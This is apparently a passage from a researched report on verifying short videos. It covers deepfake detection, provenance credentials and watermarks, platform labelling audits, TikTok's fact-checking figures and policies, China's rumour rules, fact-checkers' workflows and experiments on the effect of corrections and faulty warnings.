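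Software that looks for visual traces of AI generation didn't reliably distinguish AI-altered videos from authentic ones in Yu and colleagues' tests. When one suspicious frame was enough to flag a video, a detector called UnivFD flagged 69% of the AI-altered videos but 78% of the authentic ones. When it averaged its scores over all the frames, it flagged almost nothing. UnivFD was designed for images, and other detectors may do better. EBU Spotlight (2026), published by the European Broadcasting Union, reported mixed results with a newer video detector from Nvidia.

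### Provenance records and watermarks

Another approach is to record a file's origin when it is created. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for such records, called Content Credentials. A camera, editing program or AI generator attaches a record of how it made or changed the file, then adds a digital signature that depends on both the record and the file. If someone later changes a protected part of either, checking software should find that the signature no longer matches.

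A valid signature shows that the record hasn't changed since someone signed it. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) explains that a signature can't reveal events that nobody recorded or establish that the scene is true. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) also write, for Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, that "validated provenance data is not proof that the content is true". Viewers still have to decide whether to trust whoever signed the record.

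The records can also be unreliable. For a flood video, the most useful details would be the date and place of filming. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) put a false date on one signed image and a false location on another, and the checking software displayed them without a warning. They also found that two approved checking tools could disagree about the same image, and that some credentials became impossible to verify within months. The standard's designers have adopted some of their suggestions, but Golaszewski and colleagues still advise against relying on the standard for journalism or legal evidence.

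Content Credentials are also easy to lose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that they are optional, and that screenshots, re-encoding and most upload processes remove them. Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, found that saving an AI-generated video to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere could strip the information. A missing credential therefore doesn't suggest that a video is fake, since most genuine videos won't have one.

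An invisible watermark is harder to remove than an attached credential because it is part of the picture or sound. To add one, an AI generator makes tiny changes that people don't notice but a matching decoder can read. A watermark holds less information than a credential, but it can contain a reference number that leads back to the full record. Young and colleagues consider combining the two most promising, because the watermark may survive when the attached record doesn't.

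Most of the public watermark detectors that EBU Spotlight reviewed recognise only content from their own company's AI tools, so a negative result doesn't rule out another generator. Heavy compression, cropping or editing can weaken the watermark, and Google's detector missed an AI-generated image when someone took a photo of it displayed on a screen.

Young and colleagues also warn of "reversal" attacks, which make authentic material look synthetic or synthetic material look authentic. For example, someone could use AI to change a trivial detail in a genuine flood video so that a platform labels the whole video as AI-generated and viewers dismiss the flood as fake.

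### Whether labels survive an upload

Platforms can use credentials and watermarks to label AI-generated posts automatically, but independent tests suggest that they often fail to do so. In October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI-generated images or videos on five platforms. The platforms correctly labelled only 169. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own in-app tool.

A second audit, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of what they received, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. Results varied with the AI tool, the upload device and the platform. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026), LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube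 labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, while TikTok, LinkedIn and YouTube failed to recognise some Meta images that Instagram recognised.

If only a third of AI-generated videos carry a label, a missing label is weak evidence that a video is not AI-generated. If half the videos in a pool were AI-generated and TikTok labelled a third of those, 40% of the unlabelled videos would still be AI-generated.

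A video may lose its original credential even when a platform labels it. The *Washington Post* posted one AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight platforms, in a test that the AI Incident Database reproduces. None kept the credentials or let users see them, and only YouTube indicated that the video was AI-generated. A fact-checker who downloaded the video from any of these platforms would have had no signed record to examine.

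TikTok acknowledged the problem in *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025) and announced an invisible watermark that only TikTok could read. It planned to add the watermark to material made with its own AI tools and to uploads with Content Credentials. In July 2026, it joined C2PA's steering committee and reported that it had labelled more than 3 billion videos as AI-generated, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how many AI-generated videos went unlabelled, which Indicator's audits estimate.

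In November 2026, TikTok announced a public tool that checks uploaded images and videos for TikTok's watermark, as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *TikTok adds new AI transparency and parental controls*. The tool lets outside fact-checkers read the watermark, which they couldn't do before. But it identifies only material made or edited with TikTok's own AI features. EBU Spotlight, which had looked at a preview version that summer, said it would need more time to judge how effective the tool is.

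TikTok also introduced a tool that lets politicians and accounts with many followers find and report AI-generated videos that use their image without consent, according to CNA's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026). This could help a well-known doctor whose face appears in a fake advert, but it wouldn't help with Dr. Navarro, because there is no real person to report the video.

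### Authentic footage and false claims

A checker can learn about a video's history by finding the original footage or reading an intact credential, but many false claims don't depend on that history, as the examples below show.

| Video | What the original footage could show | What a reliable credential could show | What a checker would still need to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| An old flood video with a new city's name | The video was online before the claimed flood | When and where someone filmed it | Whether the named city flooded too |
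| The recut sofa video | The damage came before the restoration | That someone edited the footage | Whether the cleaner harms other sofas |
| Dr. Navarro's honey advice | Nothing, because no original exists | That an AI tool made the video | Whether honey raises testosterone |
| A presenter scraping flakes from a pan | Nothing new, if the video is unedited | That a camera recorded the scene | Whether the flakes are harmful |

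The pan video could pass every test of authenticity even though what the presenter implies about the flakes is wrong. He really did scrape the pan, and his phone could sign the recording to prove it.

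## What platforms' checking systems do in practice

If someone posted the pan video on TikTok in Europe, a fact-checker would probably never see it. Between July and December 2025, TikTok's fact-checking partners reviewed 13,267 videos from 30 countries, or about 72 a day. The total is from *Report March 2026* (2026), which TikTok submitted under the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation.

### From upload to rating

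TikTok's process follows the same steps as the fact-checking pipeline, but its own moderators stand between the software and the fact-checkers:

1. Automated systems review each video before it becomes public. Among other things, they look for sounds and images that resemble earlier violations.
2. A multimodal model can extract a specific claim for a moderator to assess.
3. A moderator with extra training in misinformation can look the claim up in a store of claims that fact-checkers have already assessed.
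4. The moderator can send the video to a partner's queue. The partner may call sources, consult public data or authenticate the footage, and then gives the video a rating.
5. The moderator decides whether to remove the video, keep it out of the For You feed, label it "unverified" or leave it alone.

Users can also report videos, and partners can flag them on their own initiative. In the US, the automated systems may send a video back to moderators once it has many views, according to TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026).

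The International Fact-Checking Network, which sets standards for the profession, has accredited all of TikTok's fact-checking partners. TikTok pays the partners standard rates and lets them decide each video's rating. But TikTok's moderators decide which videos appear in the partners' queue and what happens to a video afterwards.

A rating provides much less information than a published fact-check. When TikTok removes a video, it tells the creator which violation it found, but that doesn't show what evidence contradicts the claim. A partner may have spent hours finding the right safety assessment for the pan video, and the creator could still have no evidence to inspect. The process can therefore fall short of evidence grounding even when the research is good.

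### How many videos fact-checkers see

The figures below cover the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, from July to December 2025.

| What TikTok counted | Videos |
|---|---|
| Reviewed by a fact-checking partner | 13,267 |
| Removed after a partner's assessment | 1,600 |
| Labelled "unverified" | 9,194 |
| Removed under the misinformation policy | 220,091 |
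| Kept out of the For You feed under the misinformation policy | 299,952 |
| Labelled as AI-generated, by the creator or automatically | 32,736,187 |

The last row gives a minimum for the number of uploads, because videos with an AI label are only some of those people posted. Partners checked about one video for every 2,500 that carried an AI label. The example detector from the base-rate calculation would flag 58,500 videos in a pool of one million, more than four times as many as the partners reviewed in six months.

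The number of checks has also stopped growing. According to Greer (2025), in *TikTok's Sixth Disinformation Code Transparency Report*, it more than doubled to about 13,000 in the first half of 2025, which had more elections. It then stayed almost level in the second half, while the number of videos with an AI label rose from about 14 million to nearly 33 million. Some of that rise may come from better labelling, but fact-checkers are clearly not covering a larger share of the total.

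Only 0.7% of the videos TikTok removed for misinformation were removed because of a fact-checking partner's assessment. TikTok attributes its removals under the misinformation policy to its guidelines and to known misinformation trends. Fact-checkers may have contributed to some of the other 99.3%, because moderators can apply an earlier check to a new copy of a video, but the figures don't separate those cases from ones in which a moderator relied on the guidelines alone.

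TikTok removed about 12% of the checked videos after the check. The rest could include accurate videos, videos with claims that nobody could settle, and videos with false claims that broke no rule. In nine countries, including Germany, Italy and Spain, TikTok labelled more videos than partners had checked, so one inconclusive rating probably led to labels on several copies. Adding the 9,194 "unverified" labels to the 1,600 removals therefore doesn't show that most checks led to action.

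TikTok's fact-checking partners cover 23 languages spoken in the EEA, but they check very few videos in some countries. In six months, they checked 58 videos in Finland, about two a week, and one each in Luxembourg and Malta. Estonia had almost as many checks as Spain (326 and 349), although Spain has more than 30 times as many people. TikTok removed 28% of the videos checked in Italy but 7% of those checked in France, perhaps because moderators sent the fact-checkers different kinds of video.

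Some of TikTok's percentages are less reassuring than they sound because they can only cover violations it found. The company says it removed more than 98% of violating videos worldwide before anyone reported them, under the group of policies that includes misinformation. It also reports that fewer than one in 10,000 views in the EEA in the first half of 2025 were of videos it removed for harmful misinformation. The European audit's 25% isn't directly comparable, since it covers selected topics, but it includes false videos that TikTok left up.

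Mistaken removals seem to be common. TikTok received 62,698 appeals against misinformation removals in the EEA and reversed its decision in 45,771 of them (73%). The error rate among all removals may be lower, because creators with a good case are more likely to appeal. The reversals equal 21% of all misinformation removals in the same period, though some may concern earlier removals, because creators have 180 days to appeal. If that mismatch is small and each reversal corrected a mistake, at least one removal in five was wrong.

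The American figures are much less useful. TikTok's California report leaves out the breakdown by type of content because a federal court had found part of the state's reporting law unconstitutional. The service has also had a new US operator since January 2026. Before the November midterm elections, the company promised more monitoring of false information and misleading AI-generated content (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok outlines US election preparations*), but that doesn't show how many videos anyone checked.

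### False claims that break no rule

A fact-checker decides whether a claim is true, while a moderator decides whether a video breaks a rule. TikTok removes misinformation only if it is false and could cause harm, and its policy explicitly excludes claims that are "simply inaccurate". Other misleading videos may stay online but not appear in the For You feed. The table applies TikTok's written policy to some earlier examples, but the outcomes are interpretations that a moderator could disagree with.

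| Video | Probable outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Old flood footage presented as today's | Removal if it could cause panic, otherwise out of the feed | The policy covers both misinformation about emergencies and reused footage |
| A presenter quotes the EU's exemption for industrial PTFE as if it covered pans | Out of the feed | He misrepresents an authoritative source |
| A presenter scrapes a pan and calls the flakes poison | Possibly nothing | The claim is misleading, but the harm is hard to identify |
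| Someone claims that cabbages are made of wax | Probably nothing | The claim is false but mostly harmless |

A correct verdict of "refuted" may not change how the platform treats a video. This is defensible, because a platform that removed every inaccurate statement would remove a lot of ordinary conversation. But it means removal counts can't measure how much false content is on TikTok or how well the company recognises it.

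Moderators can also apply a rule when nobody has checked a claim. TikTok's rule against realistic AI images of children, for example, applies whether or not the video makes a false claim.

Platforms sometimes remove videos made by fact-checkers. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, posted a video with advice on avoiding misinformation about conflict in the Middle East. TikTok removed it under a rule about violent and criminal behaviour and rejected the appeal, according to Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026). One case can't show how often this happens. Fact-checking the advice wouldn't have prevented the removal, because TikTok didn't remove the video for inaccuracy.

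### What TikTok has agreed to do in Europe

The Code of Conduct on Disinformation is now part of the framework of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. Its commitments are divided into measures, and each company chooses which measures to accept.

TikTok accepted measures that require it to sign agreements with fact-checkers covering every EU country, pay them fairly, tell creators about enforcement and let creators appeal. Every six months, it also reports how many videos its partners reviewed and what happened after those reviews. The duty to cover every country sets no minimum number of checks, so a single check is enough for Malta to count as covered.

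TikTok declined measure 31.1, which asks platforms to use fact-checkers' work consistently across their services. It also declined measure 18.1, on designing recommendation systems and other features to limit the spread of disinformation. These two measures would probably matter most for a platform whose main product is a recommendation feed. TikTok keeps some misleading videos out of that feed, but under its own policy, which it can change.

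YouTube has formally refused to bring in outside fact-checkers under the Digital Services Act, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation (2025), a German political foundation.

The company writes these reports itself, and this one appears to have been updated carelessly. It lists 12 European fact-checking partners in one place and 13 in another, and it includes campaigns from early 2025 although it covers the second half of the year. These slips are a good reason to want outside tests as well, though they don't show that the main counts are wrong.

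### A test by reporting

Science Feedback and the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es ran such a test and published it in October 2026. They chose climate change because TikTok has an explicit rule against denying that it exists or misrepresenting its causes. They searched for terms common in false climate videos and used an AI model to flag 331 TikTok videos in French and Spanish that seemed to break the rule (Science Feedback, *YouTube and TikTok rarely act on climate misinformation*).

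Fact-checkers reviewed the most-viewed of the 331 videos the model flagged and confirmed that it was right about 87. The model's precision could be much higher than 87 out of 331, because they didn't review every flagged video. The team reported the 87 videos to TikTok as harmful misinformation, then another 87 from accounts that had repeatedly posted such content.

TikTok restricted only a small minority of the 174 videos. In the cases the team could trace, TikTok had recommended the video less under its conspiracy-theory rule rather than its climate rule. None of the team's 147 appeals changed TikTok's decision. If the team appealed every refusal to restrict a video and nothing else, TikTok had restricted the other 27, or about 16%. The accounts that kept posting false videos faced no visible consequences.

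The strongest result is that TikTok left up many videos about chemtrails (the belief that aircraft trails are secret chemical spraying) and geoengineering that made nearly the same claims as videos it had restricted. TikTok couldn't explain this difference by arguing that the fact-checkers had misread its climate rule, because it had applied its own conspiracy rule to one video and not to its near-copy.

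The testers' failed appeals contrast sharply with the 73% success rate for creators, but creators ask TikTok to restore a video, while the testers asked it to act on videos it had left up. Moderators may have already looked closely at the reported videos, or TikTok's appeal process may work better for creators than for people who report videos. The totals aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

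Testing a platform by reporting videos to it shows how it responds to those reports. It can't show what share of false climate videos TikTok catches, because the team searched for videos that were still online. TikTok says that 82% of its misinformation removals in the EEA happened before anyone had watched the video, and the testers couldn't have found those videos. The team also didn't report any accurate videos to TikTok for comparison, so the test doesn't show whether TikTok would have wrongly restricted those too.

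The testers have an interest in the result, since fact-checkers benefit when platforms rely on fact-checks. Science Feedback is also a TikTok partner for checking advertisements, which gives it useful knowledge of the system and, if anything, a financial reason not to antagonise the company. The disagreement over individual videos is hard to settle from outside because, as the Heinrich Böll Foundation found in 2025, no platform had defined a threshold for enforcing its climate rules.

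YouTube did no better. It did not reply when the team reported 163 videos that were earning money on the platform. YouTube's only climate rule bars advertising on such videos, but fewer than 5% showed signs of losing their adverts within 72 hours. In Spain, Maldita.es also complained to an out-of-court dispute body, which answered about 10% of the complaints within a month.

Maldita.es and the research organisation AI Forensics found a similar problem in an earlier study of the 2024 floods in Valencia, *Truth be Dammed* (2025). The study found that misleading climate videos about the floods had gained at least 8.3 million views on TikTok, and that the platform had failed to remove such videos.

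### Notes written by users

In the US, TikTok also lets users add corrections to one another's videos through a feature called Footnotes. Presser (2025) reported in *Rolling out TikTok Footnotes in the US* that nearly 80,000 people had qualified to contribute by July 2025. Contributors needed an account at least six months old and no recent violations.

In Footnotes, a contributor proposes a short note with a link, and others rate it as helpful or not. The note appears publicly only if people with different opinions agree that it helps, an approach called bridging. A note that only one political camp likes should therefore fail, however many people in that camp vote for it. *Beyond Community Notes* (Lloyd, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared Footnotes with similar systems at X, Meta and YouTube. According to the companies, all of them build on the algorithm that X published.

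TikTok opened Footnotes to its whole US audience after a three-month trial. Indicator's *I reviewed 100 of TikTok's Footnotes so you don't have to* examined 100 proposed notes at that point and expressed doubt that the feature would be a great success. TikTok gave viewers no feed of approved notes, although X and Meta both provide one.

TikTok presented Footnotes as an addition to its fact-checking programme, whereas Meta announced in January 2025 that its notes would replace professional fact-checking in the US.

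Outsiders can't easily tell how well Footnotes works. TikTok hasn't released its code or data, and it didn't give Lloyd and colleagues access as contributors. X publishes both, and Indicator reports that users there proposed 325,000 notes in one six-month period, of which 8.7%, or about 28,000, became public. Nobody outside TikTok can make the same calculation for Footnotes.

Outsiders also can't count how many footnotes cite fact-checkers. A footnote's link could lead to a published fact-check, the BfR's page on pans or a blog. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) reports that a note on X may contain several links or none. A footnote linking to the BfR's assessment would let viewers of the pan video inspect the source, which a partner's private rating doesn't. But raters can agree that a note is helpful without opening the link, so their agreement is weak evidence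 that the source supports the note.

The long wait for notes on X matters because half of a post's sharing typically happens within 6.25 hours, according to a study that Arora and colleagues cite. They matched existing notes from X to posts on the social network Bluesky to test whether notes could reach new posts faster.

Of 340 claims with a helpful note on X, 140 also appeared on Bluesky. Almost half of the matching posts (438 of 916) went up after the note was ready, so a matching system could have attached the note immediately. The researchers' system found about 70% of the known matches. On new posts, about 73% of the notes it attached were relevant.

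These results cover only claims made in text, because Arora and colleagues left out notes that depended on an image or video. X already shows some notes on other posts with matching pictures or footage, though this can attach a note to a post that makes a different claim.

### Rumour-checking in China

In a September 2026 campaign in Taiwan, TikTok encouraged people to look claims up on the website of MyGoPen, a Taiwanese fact-checker that advised it on the campaign (黃, 2026, *TikTok推動數位素養教育 邀請創作者示範如何破解網路謠言*). TikTok also suggested using an account's verification mark to judge its credibility, although the mark confirms who posted a video, not whether the claim is true.

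In mainland China, where people use Douyin and Kuaishou, the state has a much larger role. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, launched the website Piyao in 2018 and runs it with the state news agency Xinhua. The true claims in Huang and colleagues' test came from this site.

The regulator's July 2023 rules require platforms to label rumours about public policy, people's livelihoods and major emergencies. Platforms must also put the official refutation at the top of search results for the rumour and promote that refutation through their recommendation algorithms. The rules encourage platforms to label merely disputed claims and reduce their distribution. These rules go further than TikTok's European system, in which viewers may never see a fact-checker's finding.

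A refutation doesn't necessarily stop a rumour, however, as Qi and colleagues' data from Douyin and Kuaishou showed before these rules existed.

Under the 2023 rules, platforms must also verify the qualifications of accounts that post about medicine, finance, education or law, display those qualifications on the account's page, and stop unqualified accounts from posting on the subject. An account for Dr. Navarro, the AI-generated doctor with the honey advice, should fail this check because she has no licence. A cook who warns about pan coatings might not need a licence, since he could say his subject is kitchenware.

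A speaker's credentials are only indirect evidence of whether a claim is true. In the depression audit, videos by medical professionals were hardly more complete than other videos. A strict rule requiring credentials could also silence a patient who describes her own treatment accurately.

State involvement causes few problems when outsiders can test the answer. Anyone can compare Piyao's position on plastic bottles with published chemistry or a foreign regulator's assessment. Official denials of claims about a flood's death toll or a mistake by local officials are much harder to trust, because the state may be responsible for what the rumour alleges.

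On 30 December 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues in a private chat that patients had SARS. Police reprimanded him days later for making false statements. The illness was Covid-19, which is caused by a closely related virus, so his warning was sound even though he named the wrong disease. A government investigation later found the reprimand improper, and the police withdrew it. A checker who compared only his exact words with the later diagnosis would also have judged his claim false.

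An official denial is useful evidence only if the authority would have answered differently if the claim were true. Suppose a checker thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true and assumes the authority always denies false claims. If the authority would deny a true claim only 5% of the time, a denial lowers the probability to about 5%. If it would deny a true but embarrassing claim 60% of the time, the probability falls only to 37.5%.

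Authorities elsewhere also have interests. The FDA's reassurance about non-stick pans supports its own decision to authorise the coatings. But the BfR, which had no part in that decision, reached much the same view, and critics of both agencies can publish their objections. When platforms must label and demote whatever the state calls a rumour, contrary evidence becomes harder to find, so failing to find any proves little. A checker should rate a claim about a disputed flood toll "insufficient" unless there are hospital records, satellite images or witnesses whose accounts don't depend on the officials.

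## Studies of fact-checkers and viewers

Most fact-checking organisations that commonly deal with falsehoods from TikTok are not partners in its fact-checking programme. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) draws on a survey of 141 fact-checking organisations in 71 countries. Of the 137 that answered the relevant questions, 59.1% (about 81) named TikTok as a common source of the falsehoods they dealt with, but only 14.6% (about 20) were partners in the programme. At least 61 organisations were therefore handling false claims from TikTok without a partnership.

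About 62% of these organisations have ten or fewer full-time employees. In 2025, 38% cut staff and 23% added some. The survey doesn't give the share that check videos. In it, 72.3% consider short video one of the best ways to reach new audiences, but that figure concerns the videos they publish.

### How fact-checkers choose and check claims

For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents and asked each to talk through a recent claim. The interviewees find claims in trending posts on TikTok, Facebook and X, and in tips from the public. At one Nigerian organisation, journalists propose claims at a weekly meeting, where the team discusses which are trending and checkable.

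*Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) describes the choice of which claims to check as a balance between the harm a claim could do and the effort of checking it. The pan video would therefore be a less attractive choice than an old flood video, which usually takes much less work to check. The paper also warns developers against treating past choices as a guide to what is worth checking, because fact-checkers lack the staff to check many worthwhile claims.

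Fact-checkers first look for an earlier check of the claim they have chosen, according to *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (2023). The fact-checkers Warren and colleagues interviewed then look for primary sources, such as court documents, official statements and original footage. One avoids citing news reports because they add interpretation. She would probably not have accepted the three web pages that the greedy search used to support the claim about the dog's tumour.

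If the documents don't settle a claim, fact-checkers ask experts. Some drop claims they still can't resolve, while others publish an "unverifiable" verdict and describe what they found.

### How long a check takes

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how long a professional takes to check a short video, so the 30 minutes in the earlier queue calculation remains an assumption. Review takes further time. One Polish organisation publishes an article only if the whole team agrees with it, and an American journalist recalled redoing the checks on one story about seven times as the drafts changed.

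*Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) found that the first fact-check of an election rumour appeared a median of three days after the rumour's peak on X. For 32% of the rumours that anyone checked, the delay was more than a week. These delays can include time before anyone started the check, so one that appeared after three days might have taken only two hours of work.

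*Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (2020) timed volunteers as they checked text claims. Their times formed two clusters, probably because they could judge some claims (such as a shark swimming on a Houston freeway) by common sense but had to investigate others. They worked faster when they received a brief with relevant evidence.

If checks of videos follow the same pattern, the average time per check would be a poor basis for planning. Suppose nine checks out of ten take 10 minutes each and the tenth takes eight hours. The average is 57 minutes, but no check takes close to that, and most of the work goes into the one hard claim. Software that speeds up only the easy checks would then save little time.

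### What fact-checkers would hand to software

By the end of 2025, 53.3% of the organisations in the network's survey had built AI tools into their work. They used AI mostly for research (77.4%) and translation (55.5%). Over the next three years, 73% expect it to play a supporting role and 5.8% expect it to play a leading one.

The interviews suggest why. Fact-checkers like software that monitors social media and suggests claims to check, because a bad suggestion does little harm. They also use AI to work out where a picture was taken or to search long documents. They are much more sceptical of automated verdicts, and several had received wrong answers when they asked chatbots for evidence. A Nigerian journalist also said that most AI tools couldn't understand his accent. A video checker that misunderstands speech may extract the wrong claim.

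Before trusting a machine's verdict, the interviewees want to see:

- the sources behind it, and the exact passage, frame or second of audio that matters
- the steps the system took, including its search terms and the sources it checked
- the reason for any uncertainty
- where the system's training data came from, which seven of the ten considered essential.

A confidence score doesn't meet the third need. One interviewee asked what the difference between 65 and 74 meant, and another said that a bare percentage would make him more sceptical. These fact-checkers would rather learn that the only relevant study came from a scientist with a record of retracted papers. The systems built by Chen and colleagues and by Niu and colleagues both rely on a confidence score to decide when to stop searching.

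Fact-checkers also want readers to be able to repeat the check, so some avoid paid tools. Repeating a check is harder when the evidence is a video, because a reader can search a web page for a phrase in seconds but may have to watch much of a video to find the relevant remark. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) tested an AI search system that cites YouTube videos and found that between 1 in 25 and 1 in 5 of its claims lacked support in the cited video, depending on the subject and how strict the test was. An AI checker that cites footage should therefore give the time at which the evidence appears.

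What people say they need in interviews may differ from what helps them. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which written explanations from a disinformation detector helped ordinary people, but not journalists, identify false information. *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026), which covers Community Notes and AI systems that write them, has a larger sample (29 fact-checkers) but also relies on interviews.

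*Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) studied 22 people using a browser extension for checking text articles about data. The extension had an automatic AI checker, a chatbot, and tools for making tables and charts. Participants tended to try the AI first, then make their own charts to test its conclusions. They trusted the results more when different tools agreed. Warren and colleagues' interviewees similarly run a suspicious video through several deepfake detectors. Comparing tools helps only if they make different mistakes.

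### ShortCheck

Vatndal and Setty designed ShortCheck for the task that fact-checkers are most willing to hand over. Someone uploads a video, and the system processes it with these modules:

1. **Text recognition** extracts the on-screen text.
2. **Deepfake detection** looks for synthetic faces.
3. **Speech recognition** transcribes the sound.
4. **Video summary:** one AI model describes sampled frames, and another summarises the descriptions and classifies the video as, for example, political, hostile, benign or promotional.
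5. **Buzzword detection** searches the speech and on-screen text for political slogans and coded language.
6. **Claim checking** picks out factual statements and compares them with a database of fact-checks.
7. **Scoring** adds up points from the other modules.

ShortCheck labels a video "checkworthy" if it scores more than two points, unless it is an advert. A buzzword earns two points, as does speech about a contentious issue. On-screen text and a summary about one earn 1.5 points each, and weaker signals earn less. In one example, on-screen text says that someone filmed the missile in the 2020 Beirut explosion. Under the published rules, the video gets 1.5 points for its summary, 0.7 for its on-screen text and 0.5 for its speech, a total of 2.7.

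The score can't show whether a video is accurate because it mostly reflects the video's subject and vocabulary. An accurate video about a contentious vaccine could score as high as a false one. Vatndal and Setty intend ShortCheck to support fact-checkers, who can inspect each module's output and make the decision. ShortCheck doesn't rank videos. A newsroom could sort them by score, but the published test covers only the yes-or-no label.

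That test used two sets of TikTok videos, which the researchers labelled by following the guidelines of Faktisk, a Norwegian fact-checking organisation. A video had to pose a potential public harm to count as check-worthy. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| | Norwegian influencers | Videos from fact-checking sites |
|---|---|---|
| Videos | 237 | 254 |
| Check-worthy videos | 33 | 114 |
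| Videos flagged | 71 | 80 |
| Flagged videos that were check-worthy | 30 (42%) | 66 (82%) |
| Check-worthy videos missed | 3 | 48 |

With ShortCheck, a fact-checker could watch 71 videos from the Norwegian set instead of all 237 and miss only three check-worthy ones. That would usefully reduce the work, even though ShortCheck's accuracy of 81% is lower than the 86% a program would get by flagging nothing. On the second set, which is mostly in English, ShortCheck missed 42% of the check-worthy videos. If the second set had the Norwegian set's smaller share of check-worthy videos and ShortCheck's error rates stayed the same, its precision on that set would fall from 82% to about 48%.

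The Norwegian result may also be inflated, because Faktisk had collected those videos for a study of political trolling with buzzwords, and the buzzword module draws partly on Faktisk's data. The videos in the second set came from Bu and colleagues' collection of stories that fact-checkers had investigated, but the researchers labelled more than half of them not check-worthy. Faktisk's guidelines exclude celebrity gossip, for example, which other organisations may check. One fixed scoring rule is therefore unlikely to suit every newsroom.

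The pan video might not pass either, because the summary module could treat a cooking demonstration as benign, or as an advert if the brand is visible.

The speech and buzzword modules contributed most to the results. The best deepfake detector had a precision of 99%, but its scores imply that about nine in ten of the test videos were deepfakes. It missed 43% of the deepfakes and wrongly flagged about 4% of the other videos. At the same error rates, its precision would be about 12% if only 1% of videos were deepfakes.

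*ViClaim* (2025) reports an F1 score of 0.90 for identifying check-worthy sentences in transcripts of YouTube Shorts. ShortCheck's scores for identifying check-worthy videos, 0.58 and 0.68, aren't directly comparable with ViClaim's because classifying transcript sentences doesn't involve handling on-screen text or footage.

ShortCheck would take roughly 30 to 70 seconds to process a one-minute video on the single graphics card used in the test, so it could process about 1,200 to 2,900 a day. That is plenty for a newsroom, but a million videos would take one to two years. Vatndal and Setty haven't yet tested the system with fact-checkers, so nobody has measured how much time it saves them.

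### Correction videos

A fact-check helps only if it changes what viewers believe. In *How effective are TikTok misinformation debunking videos?*, Bhargava, MacDonald and colleagues (2023) showed 1,169 Americans real TikTok videos, each person seeing videos on one of six topics, such as the claim that the sweetener aspartame causes cancer. One group watched a false video, another watched a correction, and a third watched the false video followed by the correction. Everyone then rated another true video and another false one on the same topic, and said how much they agreed with the false claim.

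On a seven-point scale, agreement with the claim was modestly lower among people who saw both videos (by 0.34 points) or only the correction (by 0.23 points) than among those who saw only the false video.

The corrections did even less to help people judge the next video. People who had seen both videos rated the new true video about four points out of 100 higher than the comparison group did, but they found the new false one almost as credible. The overall improvement in telling true from false narrowly missed statistical significance.

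*AI Can Correct but Not Convince* tested the same general idea on health claims with 996 people. It used different videos and varied whether the presenter was a scientist or an influencer, human or AI-generated, and neutral or emotional, so it isn't an exact replication. The corrections reduced belief in the false claim by about 25%. AI presenters were as effective as human ones, although viewers trusted them less and were less willing to share their videos. If people respond to false videos in the same way, their lower trust in AI presenters may not protect them much from a character like Dr. Navarro.

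### What wrong warnings do

Hartwig, Biselli and colleagues (2026), in *From TikTok to Telegram*, tested what happens when some warnings are wrong, whereas in most experiments every warning is correct. They randomly assigned 1,004 Americans to 30 groups, each using a simulated version of TikTok, Telegram or X. Everyone saw nine false and nine accurate posts, and rated how accurate each was and how likely they would be to share it.

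Control groups saw no intervention. The others received one of five:

- a professional fact-check
- a note written by other users
- a list of indicators, meaning signs of unreliability such as dramatic music
- a prompt to consider the post's accuracy
- a video about manipulation techniques, shown before the posts.

For the first four, some groups saw a version with no errors and others saw a version with five errors, in which three false posts had no warning and two accurate posts had a warning.

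With flawless warnings, people rated false posts as significantly less accurate when they saw fact-checks or indicators. Users' notes had a weaker effect. None of the interventions significantly reduced people's intention to share false posts. The results were similar on all three platforms, so short video didn't seem to make warnings less effective.

When the warnings contained errors, none of them significantly changed people's accuracy ratings. People also found the faulty versions less helpful and more annoying. In ATHENE's *New study* (2026), an interview published by a German research centre, Hartwig said the positive effect "disappeared completely". This slightly overstates the result, because each group had only about 33 people and a small effect could have gone undetected. Some of the loss may also have occurred simply because a third of the false posts had no warning. In the indicator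 groups, those posts even carried a message that they were probably accurate.

The faulty warnings were still more precise than many automated ones would be. Six of the eight were on false posts, a precision of 75%, while the example detector's precision was 15% when 1% of videos were false. The experiment is therefore a good reason not to show viewers a detector's flags without human review.

The experiment combined missed posts with wrong warnings, so its overall result can't isolate the effect of a wrong warning on an accurate post. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* provides better evidence. An AI model correctly identified 90% of false political headlines, but its fact-checks didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while fact-checks written by humans did. When the model labeled a true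 headline false, people believed that headline less.

People don't seem to reject fact-checks simply because AI was involved. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports three experiments with 3,978 people, in which fact-checks remained persuasive when readers knew about AI's role. Errors seem to be a bigger problem than the AI label, although these studies used text rather than short videos.

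### From an experiment to a feed

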